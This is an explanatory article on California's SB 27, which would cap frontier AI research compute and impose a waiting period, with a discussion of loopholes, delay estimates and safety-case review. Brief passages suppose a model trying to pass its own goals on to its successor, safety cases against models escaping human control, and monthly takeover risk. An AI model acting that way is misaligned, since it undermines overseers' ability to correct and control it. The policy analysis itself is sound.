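Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would be the first law to combine a research compute cap with a waiting period. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

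According to Lifland and colleagues, the limits would apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on compute and staff for frontier research in the past 12 months. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects the limits to cover the five fastest-moving companies, which he didn't name.

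From 1 April 2027, these developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait a certain time after last changing a frontier model's weights before using it in research. During the wait, they could keep training and testing the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. They could not use it to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how they design or train frontier models.

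The waiting period starts again each time the developer changes the weights. A developer would probably keep a fixed copy of each model to use once the waiting period ended, and continue training another copy.

From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Mowshowitz interprets this power as broad enough to allow speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before acting, which would give companies a basis for challenging a limit that seemed arbitrary.

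Only the attorney general could enforce the limits, by asking a court for an order or for daily fines. The bill has no criminal penalties. It also leaves three figures blank: the percentage for the cap, the length of the waiting period, and the share of global revenue that sets the largest fines. Nobody can yet say how much SB 27 would slow AI down, because a 60% cap with a one-week wait would change very little, while a 10% cap with a six-month wait would be severe.

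The planned start date is also optimistic. After the usual 30-day wait, SB 27 would have about 12 weeks to pass both houses and get the governor's signature before 1 April. Congress could then override the law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the article appeared.

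Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed a bill like it a year earlier, because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks the danger is urgent enough to justify that risk. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed the bill, although one at OpenAI, who writes as Roon, has doubts about capping a percentage of compute. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California legislators are also considering a stricter approach, in another package that would include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

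### How could developers get around it?

Lifland and colleagues worry most about smaller models. The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could train a new model just below that threshold and use it in research immediately. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat larger ones that have completed a months-long wait.

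At past rates of improvement, this would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Suppose the waiting period is six months, and the best model old enough to use took 10^26 FLOP to train. To match it with less than 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to make training more than ten times as efficient. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient in six months. The fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, ten times a year, implies 3.2 times. Neither is enough alone. But the developer could also train the small model on the answers of its newest large one. If this distillation cut the compute needed by another factor of three, the small model would nearly catch up at the faster rate. The bill restricts what a developer may do with a new model's output, but it isn't clear whether this would stop the developer from making a small model this way.

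The loophole would therefore be small if the permitted older models were very large, and it would grow as algorithms improved. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would create some extra work, because researchers train many small models for experiments and would have to track which ones they could use as assistants.

The same threshold affects which companies the bill covers. A developer's spending counts towards the $1 billion only if it goes on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spends $3 billion on research could put $2.1 billion into models just below the threshold and $0.9 billion into larger ones. It would then escape both limits, even for its larger models. Counting all spending on AI research would close this loophole.

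Developers could also outsource research to other firms. A start-up that spends less than $1 billion could rent a new model on the day of its release and use it to design better training methods, without a waiting period and without using the developer's cap. It could then sell the methods to the developer. For a similar rule, the AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. That would stop the most direct kind of outsourcing, but it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring the start-up's staff or reading its published papers.

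The wording of the waiting period may also cause trouble. Lifland and colleagues consider the definition good but somewhat vague. If an engineer asks a new model to explain an error message and then fixes the company's training software, the model has clearly helped with research, but it may not have made a "material" improvement. A thousand such questions a day might well add up to one. Auditors would need examples of what is and isn't allowed, and records of how staff use each model.

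### How much time would a waiting period gain?

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". An agency could make the period much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people taking part in or understanding the work. He distinguishes this from the routine use of AI to write code or filter data, which Anthropic has done for years.

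Lifland estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and the other is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
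| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Each day of waiting delays automated research by up to about a day and white-collar automation by nearly two. The longer waiting period therefore also adds one and a half to three months between the two milestones. Those months are probably among the most valuable to gain, because the AI systems available then would be much closer to the dangerous ones.

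Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version voluntarily, as an experiment. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and thinks the company would learn how to run a longer waiting period. But his estimate assumes that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, and Anthropic can't make its competitors do so.

By comparison, the six-week delay to one main training run gains only two to three days in the same model, because researchers can keep using their newest AI systems to find better methods for the run. A 14-day wait, though shorter, gains more because it applies to every new AI model and weakens the feedback each time.

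These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on some generous assumptions. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers only significant improvements, so a developer might release five small updates and use each immediately, even if together they amounted to a new generation. The estimates also depend on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. If that feedback is weak, as some evidence from 2026 allows, the same waiting period would gain much less time but would also be less necessary.

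Larsen and Dean estimate that a compute cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They describe the figure as rough and aren't very confident in any detail of their plan. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 might gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

All of these estimates come from people who work at or write for the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for a slowdown. Its team has advised the Secure AI Project on SB 27, and the two groups are still in talks. The estimates may still be right, and the AI Futures Project has been frank about the bill's faults. But nobody without a stake in the bill seems to have published comparable estimates, and the legislature should get some before it fills in the blanks in the bill.

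### Should approval depend on each model's safety?

The main alternative is to let developers move as quickly as they can show is safe. Each would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside reviewers weren't convinced, the developer would have to stop until it had dealt with their concerns.

Amodei's plan relies partly on this approach. He wants developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and Amodei also wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a process designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He prefers this to caps on research compute.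 He also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

There are good reasons to prefer safety cases if reviewers can judge them well. The AI Futures Project argues that much of the delay from a fixed cap comes early, while the models are still fairly weak, whereas reviewers can be strict when the danger is greatest. If a developer catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, reviewers can also require the developer to stop using the model until it has fixed the problem, which is a better response than slowing down by 20%. A safety review also rewards a company for choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, which a compute cap does not.

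In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) replies that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure from companies to let development continue. He thinks they would probably end up approving models that are still unsafe. Reviewers could also favour some companies over others, which would be hard to prove when every case is different.

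Another of Westover's objections would apply even if reviewers never made a mistake about a model. A developer can create danger without deploying anything, because spies might steal its methods and use them elsewhere. Waiting to slow down until a model is nearly dangerous also leaves little room for error, which he compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Slowing down now would show other companies and China that the developer is willing to give something up, which makes an agreement more likely, and would leave more time to negotiate one.

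His own proposals are strict. As a temporary measure, he suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on research compute between zero and 10% of what developers spend on compute at the end of 2026. Westover is also one of Lifland's co-authors on the SB 27 analysis, so the two arguments come from the same group and don't count as independent support for caps.

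Reviewers judging each application would need risk estimates that are difficult to make. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests letting each company run about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, that adds up to a 40% chance of a takeover in about 17 months, which the group presents as an improvement on the 75% it assumes for development at full speed. To apply this limit, a reviewer would have to distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%. That is far harder than counting chips, because no current method can do it for an event that has never happened.

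The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether reviewers are ready. Even the AI Futures Project thinks well-run safety reviews would eventually be the best system, and Lifland wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models despite his doubts about the decisions it would make. Limits have a further advantage in dealing with acceleration, because a model can be safe to use and still bring a dangerous successor forward by months. A safety case for the model wouldn't necessarily address that problem.

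### Are caps arbitrary, or bad for safety research?

The 15% cap is a guess at what would slow research substantially while leaving companies enough revenue, and a cap chosen today could be much too loose or too tight within a year. An agency can adjust it, as SB 27 would allow, but companies would then lobby over every change. Speed limits on roads are also somewhat arbitrary, and they work because drivers can follow them and the police can check them. But road regulators can learn what speed is safe from accident records, and AI regulators have no such records.

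A percentage cap also treats developers unequally. At 15%, a company with a million chips can use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 can use only 30,000. The larger company's lead may become more secure, and the smaller one will reasonably complain that the rule protects its rival. The cap also gives each developer an incentive to buy more chips, because for every 85 it uses to serve customers, it can use another 15 for research. It might even sell AI services below cost to raise its allowance. A fixed amount of research compute would remove this incentive, but the agency would have to decide how much each company gets.

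Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy to game. Developers already have to count compute and costs for other rules, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that governments base requirements on both. Under a cap, it matters more how each job is classified. When a developer answers a customer's question and later trains on the answer, the same chip time serves the customer and improves the next model. Larsen and Dean would count that time as capability work. They would also convert different chips into a common unit, so that developers couldn't choose whichever measure makes their research look smallest.

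Caps could hold back safety research, because much of it also improves capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count work towards the cap if it helps capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A developer at its limit would have to choose between such work and pure capability research, and might well choose the capability research. If the agency instead exempts everything that developers call safety research, they will apply that label to as much of their work as they can.

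The AI Futures Project proposes a partial solution that would require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for the work and share the benefits with all its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best models and methods, since publishing would reveal trade secrets. The group suggests starting with 5% of compute, letting auditors approve some redactions, and raising the share towards 25% if the research proves useful.

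A waiting period hinders safety research less if researchers can study new models immediately, as SB 27 would allow. But the AI Futures Project would drop that exemption if auditors couldn't distinguish safety work from capability work. Its suggested wait is nine months, so safety researchers would then have to use AI assistants that far out of date. That would be a serious loss if AI does most of the research by then.

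### Combining limits with safety reviews

The two approaches can work together. Leicht recommends preparing input limits, safety requirements and speed limits, and using them in sequence. He warns that if politicians become alarmed and nobody has a workable plan, they will choose something cruder, such as shutting down a laboratory. The AI Futures Project would also start with measures that are easy to enforce and add risk assessments as the assessors improve. In August it recommended either compute requirements or a rule against using recent models in research. By December, Lifland and colleagues thought a cap and a waiting period worked well together, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect once AI does most of the research.

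IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes a more cautious combination. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. It would encourage a developer to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI only if that developer crossed a threshold. Fist and colleagues also want any measure to affect only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This approach avoids needless restrictions, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a developer has reached a threshold. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard that can be.

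An agency could reduce that danger by making limits the default. Every large developer would have a moderate cap and a 90-day waiting period, and the agency could shorten the wait for a model that passed a demanding safety review. If reviewers couldn't agree, the limits would stay in place. The agency could also lengthen the wait automatically if audited records showed that AI was doing most of the research. Companies would have a reason to help develop better safety reviews, since a convincing one would save them time.
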